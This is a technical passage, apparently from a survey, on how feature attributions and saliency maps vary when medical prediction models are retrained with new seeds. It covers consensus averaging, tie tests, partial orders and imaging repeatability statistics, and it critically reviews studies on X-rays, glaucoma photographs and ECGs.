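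For questions about patients in general, the hospital can also compare types of model. Thackshanaramana's reliability score averages the rank correlation over all pairs of models that put a case in the same class. When four models scored above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when they scored below 0.5. These thresholds were chosen on the same datasets used to test them. The score also depends on which models are included. With four tree-based models and one logistic regression, six of the ten pairs compare trees with trees. If those six have a correlation of 0.9 and the other four only 0.45, the average is 0.72, and the explanation counts as reliable although the logistic regression disagrees with every other model.

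## Averaging, ties and intervals as remedies

Models that differ only in their random seed are separate draws from one distribution, so a hospital can average their attributions. The result, called a consensus attribution, varies less between runs than a single model's attribution, but it describes what such models do on average rather than what any one of them does.

### The consensus procedure

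For global importance, the procedure in *The Attribution Impossibility* has five steps:

1. Train $M$ models on the same data with the same code, each with a new random seed.
2. Compute the importance of every feature in each model, using the same explainer and the same patients.
3. Average each feature's importance over the $M$ models.
4. For each pair of features, calculate the gap between their importances in every model, and test whether the average gap differs from zero.
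5. Rank the pairs that the test separates and report the others as tied.

The test statistic is

$$Z=\frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt M},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average gap and $s$ is its standard deviation across the models. A pair counts as tied if $Z$ is below 1.96. Suppose that age is 2 points more important than blood pressure on average over 25 models, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Then $Z=2/(4/5)=2.5$, and the hospital can rank age first. With the same gap and standard deviation but only 10 models, $Z$ is 1.6 and the features are tied.

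The threshold of 1.96 is too low for small numbers of models, because $s$ is then uncertain too. With five models, enough for a first check according to the paper, the test would separate two equally important features about 12 percent of the time instead of the intended 5. A standard t-test raises the threshold to 2.78. Thirty equally important features form 435 pairs, so even with the correct threshold, a test at the 5 percent level would separate about 22 pairs by chance.

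### How many models the average needs

Let $\Delta$ be the mean gap between two importances over all the models that training could produce, and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The average gap over $M$ models has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt M$. If it is roughly normal, it has the wrong sign with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt M}{\sigma}\right).$$

This probability is 5 percent when $\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma=1.645$, which gives

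$$M=1.645^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

If the gap of 2 points and the standard deviation of 4 are the true values, $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.5 and averaging 11 models is enough to make the order of the average reliable. But averaging doesn't make the individual models agree. A single model still ranks blood pressure above age with probability $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 31 percent, so two models disagree $2\times0.31\times0.69=43$ percent of the time.

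| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Models needed for a 5% chance of a wrong order | Single models with the opposite order | Pairs of single models that disagree | Models needed for the test to separate the pair 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16% | 27% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 31% | 43% | 32 |
| 0.15 | 121 | 44% | 49% | 349 |
| 0 | No number is enough | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The last column comes from a similar formula, $M=7.85\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. Here $M$ is almost three times as large because the test has to rule out chance as well as get the order right. In the example, a hospital that trained 11 models and then applied the test would report a tie about 60 percent of the time.

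*The Attribution Impossibility* suggests estimating $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ from a pilot run of five models. This gives only a rough estimate of the required $M$, because $M$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$, and the 95 percent confidence interval for $\sigma^2$ runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times its estimate.

For worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so about 120 models are needed according to the formula. The paper reports a flip rate of 29.8 percent for averages of 25 models and zero for averages of 50. By the formula, an average of 50 models would still put the two features in the wrong order 14 percent of the time. The reported rate was probably zero because the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 used the same models and gave the same result.

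The paper also states that a pair with $Z$ above 1.96 has a flip rate of at most about 2.5 percent. This bound holds for the average but not for single models. With 25 models, a $Z$ of 1.96 corresponds to a $\Delta/\sigma$ of 0.39, so about 35 percent of single models have the opposite order.

### When two features are equally important

If $\Delta$ is zero, the average gap shrinks as $M$ grows, but it is still equally likely to be positive or negative. Two teams that each average 10,000 models will therefore rank the features in opposite orders half the time, just like two teams with one model each. More computation can't remove this instability because, by the impossibility theorem, any complete ranking that follows the models has it.

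Reporting ties makes opposite orders rare. With a test at the 5 percent level, each team reports a tie 95 percent of the time. Both do so 90 percent of the time, and they publish opposite orders in only $2\times0.025^2$, or about 0.1 percent, of cases. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that averaging produces an exact tie when each feature dominates in equally many models. Real ensembles rarely meet this condition, and the 25 models that the paper recommends can't be divided equally between two features.

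A reported tie means that the models used were not enough to separate the features, which is weaker than showing that the features matter equally. Enough models will separate almost any pair. At $\Delta/\sigma=0.15$, a thousand models give a $Z$ of about 4.7, although 44 percent of single models put the two features in the opposite order. A hospital should therefore publish each ranking with the share of models that match it.

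Two features can also each tie with a third but not with each other. If the average importances of age, blood pressure and pulse are 10, 9 and 8 points, and each gap has a standard error of 0.6, the test separates age from pulse ($Z=3.3$) but neither from blood pressure ($Z=1.7$).

Retraining models with new seeds on the same records can settle the order of the features only for those records. When Caraker and colleagues crossed seven datasets with seven training seeds, averaging reduced the variation due to seeds by 86 percent but the variation due to datasets by only 31 percent. Another hospital's patients could produce a different consensus order, however many models each hospital trained.

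### DASH

Caraker and colleagues built the averaging step into a longer procedure called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). It trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings, and each tree can use only 10 to 50 percent of the features. It keeps the models whose validation scores are close to the best, then selects up to 30 that rely on the features in different ways. It then averages their SHAP values and shows how much each feature's values vary between models.

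The table gives the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from 50 repetitions of each method. The data also changed between repetitions for the artificial datasets, but not for the real ones.

| Data | One tuned model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, linear, $\rho=0.9$ | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Artificial, nonlinear, $\rho=0.9$ | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
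| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging. Plain averaging over seeds did as well as DASH on the linear data and nearly as well on house prices. DASH's search for dissimilar models seems to add little. Models picked at random from those that passed the quality filter scored 0.919 on breast cancer and 0.968 on superconductors. The low score of 0.376 for one tuned model overstates the effect of the seed, because each repetition chose the best of 30 combinations of settings, so the settings could change along with the seed.

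Restricting the features available to each tree changes what the average describes. If a tree can't use a patient's blood pressure, it may use a correlated measurement instead, which then gains importance. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that DASH spreads importance across correlated features partly by design. A hospital whose model can use all the features at every split would be averaging over a different family of models from the one it uses.

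*The Attribution Impossibility* compares averaging with two other remedies on artificial data. The rankings of correlated feature pairs flipped 16 to 19 percent of the time with single models and 3 to 4 percent with averages of 25 models. Averaging SHAP values over resampled cases within one model didn't help, since that reduces only the explainer's error. A method that left features with overlapping confidence intervals unranked had flip rates of 0.2 to 3.1 percent, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

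The paper also argues that no unbiased method can estimate the average attribution more precisely than averaging does with the same number of models. The proof holds if the attributions are normally distributed, and the researchers found no clear departure from normality for 412 of the 435 breast cancer pairs. With heavier tails, the median can be more precise than the mean, and it is less sensitive to a few failed training runs.

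### Keeping only the orderings that all models share

A stricter rule ranks one feature above another only if every model does. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) developed this rule for neural networks in *Partial order*, an early version of their work on Rashomon sets. They trained about 1,000 networks for each of two regression tasks and kept those that predicted better than a random forest.

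One method first computes a confidence interval for each attribution to allow for the explainer's sampling error. Within each network, feature $i$ ranks below feature $j$ only if the whole interval for $|\phi_i|$ lies below the interval for $|\phi_j|$. The final ranking is a partial order containing only the relations that hold in every network. For example, age and blood pressure might both rank above pulse while neither ranks above the other.

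Adding more networks can remove a relation from this order but never reverse one, whereas it can reverse relations in a ranking based on averages. Laberge and colleagues found that the partial orders remained informative even with about 1,000 networks. Much of the complete ranking produced by averaging had no support from the consensus.

Unanimous agreement is also evidence about individual models. If 1,000 independently trained networks all rank two features in the same order, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of networks trained the same way would reverse it. With 25 networks, the limit is 11 percent. In the earlier example, where 31 percent of models rank blood pressure above age, 11 models would all rank age first less than 2 percent of the time. So the partial order would almost always leave the pair unranked, although the average of the same models would usually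 rank age first.

However, a single unusual network can remove a relation. If 3 percent of networks reverse a pair, all 25 networks in a set will order it the same way 47 percent of the time. Two teams would therefore differ about half the time on whether to rank the pair, though they would practically never publish opposite orders. The relations also hold only for the networks in the pool, which are a sample from one training procedure and don't include every good model.

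Averages and partial orders can rank features differently when attributions differ in sign across networks. Suppose one network gives age +0.2, another gives it −0.2, and both give blood pressure +0.1. Age has the larger absolute attribution in both networks, so the partial order ranks it first. But averaging the signed attributions gives 0 for age and 0.1 for blood pressure. DASH averages signed SHAP values, whereas *The Attribution Impossibility* defines the consensus as an average of absolute values, which would keep age first.

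### Distributions and intervals

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, estimate the whole distribution of each feature's importance. Their method draws a bootstrap sample of the cases, in which some appear more than once and others not at all, and trains a model on it. It then adds up the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the cases left out. After many repetitions, the score for feature $j$ is

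$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the feature's importance is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the nonzero values and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. The score rewards steadiness as well as size. A feature with a median of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 64, while one with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores only 50. A reader who takes the result as a ranking of importance would get these two the wrong way round.

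Xiang and colleagues tested the score on 600 artificial cases with 1,000 features, ten of them informative. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, the score ranked eight of the ten in the top 12 and the lowest at 85th. With 10 runs, eight were still in the top 12, but the lowest fell to 317th. A single SHAP run gave four of the ten an importance of zero, including the one with the strongest effect. These results show that repetition helps, but not that the formula improves on a plain average of the same bootstrap runs, which the study didn't include.

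Xiang and colleagues justify using few runs by proving that the total importance is approximately normal when there are many cases. The proof assumes that the attributions of different cases are independent, but attributions within a run come from the same model and so share its errors. The approximation also failed on a leukaemia dataset with 72 samples and 7,129 gene measurements, because a few samples dominated the variance. For that dataset, the researchers estimated the shape of the distribution directly from 500 runs.

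The bootstrap measures how results would vary with somewhat different patients, which changing the seed on fixed data can't capture. But Xiang and colleagues kept the models' seed fixed and left the study of model randomness to future work. A hospital could measure both sources of variation together by changing the seed with every bootstrap sample.

It should be clear whether an interval covers the average attribution or the attribution from a single model. Suppose age contributes 10 points on average over 25 models, with a standard deviation of 3. The 95 percent interval for the average is about 10 ± 1.2, but the interval for one newly trained model is about 10 ± 6.3. Training more models narrows the first interval towards zero width, while the second never gets much narrower than ± 6. A doctor who wants to know how much an explanation could change when the hospital retrains its model needs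 the second interval.

### Repeated seeds in medical data

Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing machine learning for reproducible and explainable results*, tested repeated training on datasets that included breast cancer, diabetes, glaucoma and Alzheimer's disease. For each patient, they trained a random forest on all the other patients up to 400 times, with a new random seed each time. Whenever the forest classified the patient correctly, they recorded the forest's most important features. They combined these records into a feature ranking for each patient, then combined the patients' rankings into one for the group.

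With ordinary validation, changing the seed from 42 to 43 changed the order of the leading features in the breast cancer data. The group ranking from repeated trials stabilized within 256 trials for breast cancer and 400 for diabetes. In the Alzheimer's data, four of the top five features were among those that an earlier study had found to differ most clearly between patients and healthy people. That study used the same 48 people, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

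Vos and colleagues judged stability by whether further trials still changed the ranking. A stricter test would repeat the whole procedure with a separate set of seeds. Their seeds also overlapped, because each was the sum of the patient's number and the trial number. With 683 patients and 400 trials, about 273,000 forests shared only 1,082 different seeds. The forests for two patients also share almost all their training data, so the group ranking is based on far fewer independent runs than there were forests.

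Vos and colleagues used the random forest's built-in importance measure, which describes a forest's behaviour over its training data, so their rankings for individual patients do not explain those patients' predictions. A patient's own measurements affect the ranking only by determining which forests classify that patient correctly. If every forest does, the ranking is the average importance in forests trained on everyone else. In the Alzheimer's data, every patient's ranking matched the group's, as expected if nearly all the forests were right.

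### What a consensus attribution explains

In the earlier hospital example, the models give age 12 points and blood pressure 4 for 60 percent of seeds, and the reverse for the other 40 percent. The mean gap is 1.6 points and its standard deviation is 7.8, so averaging 65 models is enough to rank age first with 95 percent probability. The average approaches 8.8 points for age and 7.2 for blood pressure, but no individual model has attributions close to these. The same could happen wherever explanations form clusters, which EvoXplain is designed to detect. A hospital should therefore plot the individual attributions before publishing their average.

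The consensus also doesn't explain the deployed model's decision about one patient, for whom age may have contributed 12 points rather than 8.8. The attributions may also add up to a different total. If the deployed model predicts a risk of 26 percent, the average model predicts 22 percent and every model gives the reference patient 10 percent, the consensus attributions add up to 12 points, while the deployed model's add up to 16.

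*The Attribution Impossibility* overlooks this in an example about loans. A lender's models sometimes give low income as the main reason for a refusal and sometimes a high debt-to-income ratio. The paper recommends telling the applicant that the two are jointly the main factors. This may be true of the lender's models in general, but it would misinform an applicant who was refused by a model that relied almost entirely on income. Caraker and colleagues describe a better use for DASH, as an audit in which the lender keeps explaining its deployed model and records next to that explanation which rankings change when it trains other models.

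Deploying the ensemble itself avoids the problem. If each patient's risk is the average prediction of $M$ models, then for SHAP and Integrated Gradients

$$\phi\!\left(\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^M f_k\right)=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^M\phi(f_k),$$

as Laberge and colleagues point out. The consensus attribution is then exactly the attribution of the deployed predictor, and 8.8 and 7.2 points correctly describe how it reached its result. Averaging can improve predictions as well. On the linear data with $\rho=0.9$, Caraker and colleagues measured an error of 0.576 for the average over seeds, compared with 0.613 for one tuned model.

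For the equality to hold, the average must include exactly the deployed models, so a DASH selection qualifies only if the hospital deploys it. The attributions must keep their signs. Every model needs the same background data and, if the explainer samples, the same seed. The attributions must also explain the quantity that the ensemble averages. If two models predict risks of 50 and 90 percent, averaging the probabilities gives 70 percent, while averaging the log-odds, the scale on which XGBoost classifiers add up their trees, gives a risk of 75 percent. Attributions of the log-odds therefore don't explain an ensemble that averages probabilities.

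An ensemble's explanation can still change when the hospital retrains all the models in the ensemble. Averaging three independent models reduces the standard deviation by only 42 percent, and the small ensembles that Watson and colleagues tested still had low consistency scores.

Averaging also keeps any mistake that all the models share, such as reliance on the metal token in chest X-rays. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-REFINE*, warn that a stable explanation may describe a stable shortcut. Their system for predicting age from brain scans keeps an explanation only if it recurs across seeds and passes a separate faithfulness test, and then checks it against published research.

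### The cost of training many models

For small tabular models, the extra computing time is minor. On artificial data with 5,000 cases, DASH took about 140 seconds per run, compared with 44 seconds for choosing one tuned model. If a network takes a week to train, however, 11 models take 11 weeks of computing, and the 121 needed for a pair like worst perimeter and worst area take more than two years. The hospital can train them in parallel, but it still has to pay for the computing.

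*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes starting with five models and adding more, up to 25, only while some pairs of features remain unclear. It estimates that this would require about 12 models on average. Testing repeatedly as models are added makes it more likely that equal features will be separated by chance, so the thresholds should be stricter than 1.96, as the paper acknowledges.

The paper also proves that reliably telling an unstable pair from a stable one takes at least $\sigma^2/(8\Delta^2)$ models, or six when $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.15. It concludes that no method can use fewer, including methods based on the curvature of the loss. But the proof covers only methods that assess a pair by training models and computing their attributions. For linear regression, a single fit gives the whole ellipsoid of good models, and therefore every feature order those models allow.

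For large pre-trained networks, one can save compute by repeating only the final stage of training, as Bogaert and colleagues did with CamemBERT. But a tie or an interval calculated from such models doesn't account for the randomness of the pre-training.

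## Testing explanations as medicine tests its measurements

Radiologists who measure a tumour twice seldom get exactly the same volume, so before they can tell a patient that it has grown, they need to know how much the measurement varies when the tumour has not changed. Medical imaging has standard ways to measure this variation, and researchers can use much of the same study design to test feature attributions.

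### How radiologists test a tumour volume

A quantitative imaging biomarker is a number computed from a scan that describes something in the patient's body, such as the volume of a tumour. *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers* (Ye, Lim and Huang, 2022) distinguishes the repeatability of such a number from its reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely repeated measurements of a patient agree under identical conditions, with the same scanner, procedure and software. Reproducibility is how closely they agree under different conditions, such as another scanner, hospital or person reading the scan.

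To test repeatability, researchers usually scan each patient twice a short time apart, so the tumour cannot change between scans. Any difference between the two tumour volumes then comes from the measurement.

The Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), part of the Radiological Society of North America, turns such results into rules for doctors. For lung tumours, QIBA's *CT Tumor Volume Change for Advanced Disease (CTV-AD)* (2022) gives the measured change above which a doctor can be 95 percent confident that the volume has really changed:

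| Longest diameter at first scan | Standard deviation of repeated measurements | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50–100 mm | 8.5% | 24% |
| 35–49 mm | 10.3% | 29% |
| 10–34 mm | 14.1% | 39% |

A tumour 40 mm across has a volume of about 34 cm³. If the next scan gives 40 cm³, the 18 percent increase could be measurement error. An increase to 46 cm³, or 35 percent, would count as growth.

These thresholds apply only if the hospital follows checklists for its equipment and staff. Image slices must be between 0.5 and 2.5 mm thick, the patient must hold their breath the same way for both scans, and the software must compute volumes to within 5 percent of the true value. If a different radiologist or program measured the first scan, the radiologist measuring the second must remeasure the first. QIBA estimates that changing both the radiologist and the program between scans raises the threshold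 for the smallest tumours from 39 to about 136 percent, even on the same scanner. The thresholds come from earlier studies and expert judgement, and QIBA notes that studies strictly following the checklists have not yet fully confirmed them.

### The repeatability coefficient and the intraclass correlation

Suppose that each measurement of a patient has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the within-subject standard deviation. The difference between two measurements then has a variance of $2\sigma_w^2$, and 95 percent of such differences are smaller than the repeatability coefficient:

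$$\mathrm{RC}=1.96\,\sqrt2\,\sigma_w\approx2.77\,\sigma_w.$$

QIBA's thresholds follow from this formula, since 2.77 times 8.5 percent is 24 percent. *Multiparametric magnetic resonance imaging for radiotherapy response evaluation* applies the same formula to a measure of how freely water moves through a tumour. Repeated scans of seven patients gave a within-subject standard deviation of 0.06 × 10⁻³ mm²/s, so the repeatability coefficient was 0.17 × 10⁻³ mm²/s. The researchers treated only changes larger than this as real.

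The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation between measurements that comes from real differences between patients:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance of the patients' true values. On the scale used in *Prospective inter- and intra-tracer repeatability analysis of radiomics features*, reliability is poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5, good from 0.75 and excellent from 0.9. That study applied the scale to the lower end of the confidence interval, so an estimate of exactly 0.5 would count as poor.

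The intraclass correlation depends on which patients take part. If the within-subject variance is 0.04, the correlation is 0.5 in a group whose true values have a variance of 0.04, but 0.2 in a more uniform group with a variance of 0.01. The repeatability coefficient is 0.55 in both groups. Ye and colleagues therefore stress that the patients in such a study must represent the population in which doctors will use the measurement.

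The right index also depends on the user. *Test-retest reliability of myelin imaging in the human spinal cord* recommends that clinicians following one patient use the minimum detectable change, a threshold of the same kind as the repeatability coefficient. It suggests that researchers comparing populations use a confidence interval for the average difference between scans.

### Patients, training runs and explainer runs

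To apply this design to attributions, the hospital can treat its patients as the subjects, and the training runs and explainer runs as repeated measurements. Suppose it trains 10 models with new seeds, explains the same 50 patients with each model, and runs the explainer twice every time, which gives 1,000 explanations. Let $\phi_{ijk}$ be the attribution of one feature, say blood pressure, for patient $i$ in training run $j$ and explainer run $k$. Adapting the model that Ye and colleagues use for scans gives

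$$\phi_{ijk}=\mu+P_i+T_j+(PT)_{ij}+E_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $P_i$ is patient $i$'s usual distance from it. $T_j$ is the shift that training run $j$ causes for all patients, $(PT)_{ij}$ is the run's additional effect on patient $i$, and $E_{ijk}$ is the explainer's sampling error. The variances of these terms are called variance components.

The hospital can estimate the components in turn. Half the average squared difference between paired explainer runs gives the explainer's variance, say 0.01. The hospital then averages each pair and calculates how much a patient's result varies across the ten models. If this variance is 0.035, the explainer accounts for 0.005 of it, because averaging two runs halves its variance, and retraining accounts for the other 0.03. Suppose that the variance between patients, after a similar correction, is 0.04. The intraclass correlation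 across retrained models is then

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{0.04}{0.04+0.03+0.01}=0.5.$$

The repeatability coefficient is $2.77\sqrt{0.01}\approx0.28$ when the hospital reruns only the explainer, and $2.77\sqrt{0.03+0.01}\approx0.55$ when it also retrains the model. Imaging researchers might call the second figure a reproducibility coefficient, which QIBA (2017) lists as a separate index in its guidance on performance claims.

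| Result the hospital reports | Variance for one patient | Repeatability coefficient | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explainer run, model fixed | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| One explainer run, model retrained | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Average of ten explainer runs, model retrained | 0.031 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Average over five retrained models | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

With these variances, ten times as much work on the explainer barely reduces the coefficient, while averaging over five models cuts it by more than half.

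These explanations would count as "good" in a study that only reruns the explainer. Training variation can even raise the intraclass correlation in the first row. If retraining affects each patient differently, those effects stay the same while the model is fixed, so they look like real differences between patients. The intraclass correlation is 0.80 if retraining shifts all patients equally and 0.88 if it affects each patient independently.

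Suppose a patient's blood pressure had an attribution of 0.60 before treatment and has 0.25 afterwards, a change of 0.35. If both explanations come from the same model, the change exceeds the 0.28 limit for a single model and reflects the patient's new measurements. If the hospital retrained the model in between, the change is within the 0.55 that retraining alone could cause. In that case, the hospital should run the patient's earlier record through the new model and compare the two explanations from that model, just as QIBA's rule calls for measuring the first scan again.

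A single coefficient for all patients can mislead, because the formula assumes everyone's error is equally large. For a linear model, the attribution is $w(x-\bar z)$, so an error in the weight changes the attribution more for patients further from the average. If the weight varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the repeatability coefficient is 1.1 for a patient 2 units from the average but 0.06 for one 0.1 units away. When errors grow with the size of a measurement, Ye and colleagues recommend taking logarithms. That works for tumour volumes but not for attributions, which can be negative or zero. The hospital could instead estimate a separate coefficient for each patient from that patient's repeated explanations.

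### Eight saliency methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran one of the best-known tests of this kind in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used 10,675 chest X-rays from a dataset on pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung, and 14,863 from a dataset on pneumonia. For each disease they trained two copies of InceptionV3, an image classifier, and one DenseNet121, which has a different architecture. The three classifiers for each disease performed similarly, ranking a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it 89 to 91 percent of the time for pneumothorax and 93 to 94 percent for pneumonia.

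Arun and colleagues explained the classifiers with eight methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of it, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM (which combines the previous two), and XRAI, which scores regions of the image instead of single pixels. They called agreement between the two copies of InceptionV3 repeatability and agreement between the two architectures reproducibility. In medical terms, even comparing the two copies changes the conditions if each trained model is treated as a separate instrument.

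Arun and colleagues compared heatmaps by structural similarity (SSIM). For pneumothorax, the average similarity between heatmaps from the two copies ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. Between architectures, it ranged from 0.169 for plain gradients to 0.487 for XRAI. As a high benchmark, they trained two copies of U-Net, a network that outlines the diseased area, and the similarity between their outputs was 0.976.

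Agreement was better on pneumonia. The similarity between retrained copies ranged from 0.270 for SmoothGrad to 0.836 for XRAI, and the similarity between architectures ranged from 0.184 to 0.754 for the same methods. The comparison networks for pneumonia were two copies of RetinaNet, which draws boxes around the diseased area, and their similarity was 0.802. XRAI's score between retrained copies was the only result in the study to exceed that of its comparison networks.

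The study also tested whether the heatmaps found the disease. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when a map ranks every diseased pixel above every other pixel. On pneumothorax, XRAI scored 0.224 and U-Net scored 0.404. The study also scored a single fixed picture, the average of all the outlines experts had drawn on the training and validation images. It scored 0.142, and XRAI was the only heatmap method to do significantly better. On pneumonia, XRAI was again the only heatmap method to beat the fixed picture, with 0.519 against 0.465, while RetinaNet scored 0.596.

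The comparison between trained models is weaker than it looks, although researchers have often used these results as evidence that saliency maps are unreliable. Each retraining result comes from one pair of networks. The ranges Arun and colleagues report around their averages describe the spread between X-rays, so they don't show how much a third copy might have differed. With two training runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for a standard deviation between runs extends from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate, compared with 0.69 to 1.83 times for ten runs. Both copies also started from the same pre-trained weights, which probably made them more alike than networks trained from scratch.

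Arun and colleagues passed a method if its similarity was above 0.5, which they justify as the midpoint between no similarity and identical images. By this standard, XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM passed for retraining on pneumothorax, and none of the eight passed for a change of architecture. But 0.5 has no special meaning for SSIM, because the similarity to expect by chance depends on what a method's heatmaps usually look like. The paper's supplement contains a better reference, the average similarity between heatmaps of randomly chosen pairs of X-rays:

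| Heatmaps compared | XRAI, pneumothorax | SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | XRAI, pneumonia | SmoothGrad, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray, two trained copies | 0.643 | 0.176 | 0.836 | 0.270 |
| Same X-ray, trained network and one with random weights | 0.814 | 0.565 | 0.723 | 0.253 |
| Different X-rays, one trained network | 0.631 | 0.314 | 0.646 | 0.315 |

On pneumothorax, XRAI's heatmaps for the same X-ray in two networks were hardly more alike than its heatmaps for different X-rays in one network. SmoothGrad's were less alike on both datasets. XRAI passed the threshold of 0.5 on pneumothorax largely because its heatmaps all resemble one another. On pneumonia, its heatmaps for the same X-ray in two networks were clearly more alike than those for different X-rays in one network.

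The second row of the table casts further doubt on XRAI's apparent stability. For pneumothorax, replacing the network's weights with random numbers changed XRAI's heatmaps less than retraining the network did. XRAI takes its regions from the image, so part of the pattern stays the same regardless of what the network has learned.

The high standard isn't a fair comparison either. U-Net and RetinaNet learned from outlines or boxes marking the disease, so training pushed both copies of each network towards the same output. The classifiers learned only whether each X-ray showed the disease, so two copies could reach the right answer using different parts of the image. U-Net's output should also be mostly black, which by itself raises SSIM. The comparison supports the paper's advice to use a detection or segmentation network to locate disease, but it doesn't show how similar two explanations of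 a classifier should be.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), an earlier short paper on the pneumonia data, compared heatmaps by Spearman's correlation. Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across architectures by that measure, whereas XRAI came first by SSIM.

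### Glaucoma and electrocardiograms

Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, 2023) used 739 photographs of the back of the eye to train 20 networks to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They divided the training images into five parts and trained each of four architectures five times, leaving out a different part each time. Any two training sets for one architecture shared three-quarters of their images.

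The researchers measured how much of each heatmap's most strongly highlighted area fell in each of seven regions, six sectors of the optic disc and the background, rather than comparing pixels. Doctors use these sectors to describe glaucoma damage. Shifting a heatmap by a few pixels would usually leave the result unchanged. Agreement was still low. For two of the architectures, the median Spearman correlation between training runs was mostly between 0 and 0.25. It was higher for the other two, with some correlations above 0.5. The average correlation between architectures was about 0.125, which was no better than the correlations between trained networks and networks with random weights, which fell between about −0.25 and 0.25.

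Each training set had only one model per architecture, so the design can't separate the effect of new images from the effect of new random choices in training. The networks also trained on fewer than 600 photographs, and more data might have made them more alike.

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise*, used far more data and changed only the seeds. They trained 90 networks, ten with different seeds for each of nine diagnoses, on 871,273 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. For every diagnosis, the models' average area under the ROC curve was above 0.95, so on average they ranked a random ECG with the diagnosis above a random one without it more than 95 percent of the time.

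Arends and colleagues applied 12 explanation methods to the models and found an average Pearson correlation of 0.52 between explanations from different seeds. Most methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65, with Guided Grad-CAM lowest at 0.29 and SmoothGrad highest at 0.82. Even for sinus rhythm, the normal heartbeat, the correlation was 0.57. A very large dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that explanations will agree.

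SmoothGrad was the least repeatable of the eight methods on chest X-rays but the most repeatable of the 12 on ECGs. The ECGs may have suited it better, since every recording was a single averaged beat in a standard position, and Arends and colleagues smoothed all the attributions before comparing some of the methods. A hospital can't assume that a method found stable on one kind of data will be stable on another.

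SmoothGrad's correlation also didn't fall to zero when the researchers randomized all the weights of one network, so some of its agreement probably came from the shape of the ECG. But its explanations still depended partly on the model. When the researchers altered the 30 percent of each ECG that SmoothGrad rated most important, the area under the ROC curve fell to about 0.50, the level of guessing, and no other method caused a larger drop.

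Arends and colleagues treat disagreement between seeds as evidence against the methods, citing the principle that functionally equivalent models should have the same attributions. But models can be equally accurate without being functionally equivalent, so a correlation of 0.52 may partly reflect real differences between the networks.

### Studies that report stable explanations

Other medical studies report high consistency, and the difference often comes from what they compared. In *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of networks that detect poor-quality images. The tasks were to find foreign objects, such as buttons, in chest X-rays and to recognize heart scans in which the outflow tract of the left ventricle appears where it shouldn't. They trained each network three times with different seeds and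 repeated the experiment with a second architecture.

They scored each method by the "pointing game", in which a heatmap succeeds if its brightest point lies within 15 pixels of a box around the target. On the X-rays, the best version of a method called NormGrad succeeded 85.3 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points between training runs. Another version's success rates on the two architectures differed by 0.1 percentage points.

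These figures show that the average success rate is stable, but not that the models give the same explanation for each image. Two models that each succeed on 85 percent of the images could fail on entirely different ones, so that one would find the object and the other would miss it in 30 percent of images. Consistency across architectures is measured as the difference between average scores, which would still be zero. It would also be zero for two models that failed on every image.

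The heart scans gave less stable results. With one architecture, a version of NormGrad that used a single layer of the network succeeded 43 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points between seeds. With the other architecture, it succeeded 73 percent of the time. Combining several layers reduced the standard deviation to 6 points and the gap between architectures to half a point. The stability Ozer and colleagues report therefore depends on the task and the version of the method.

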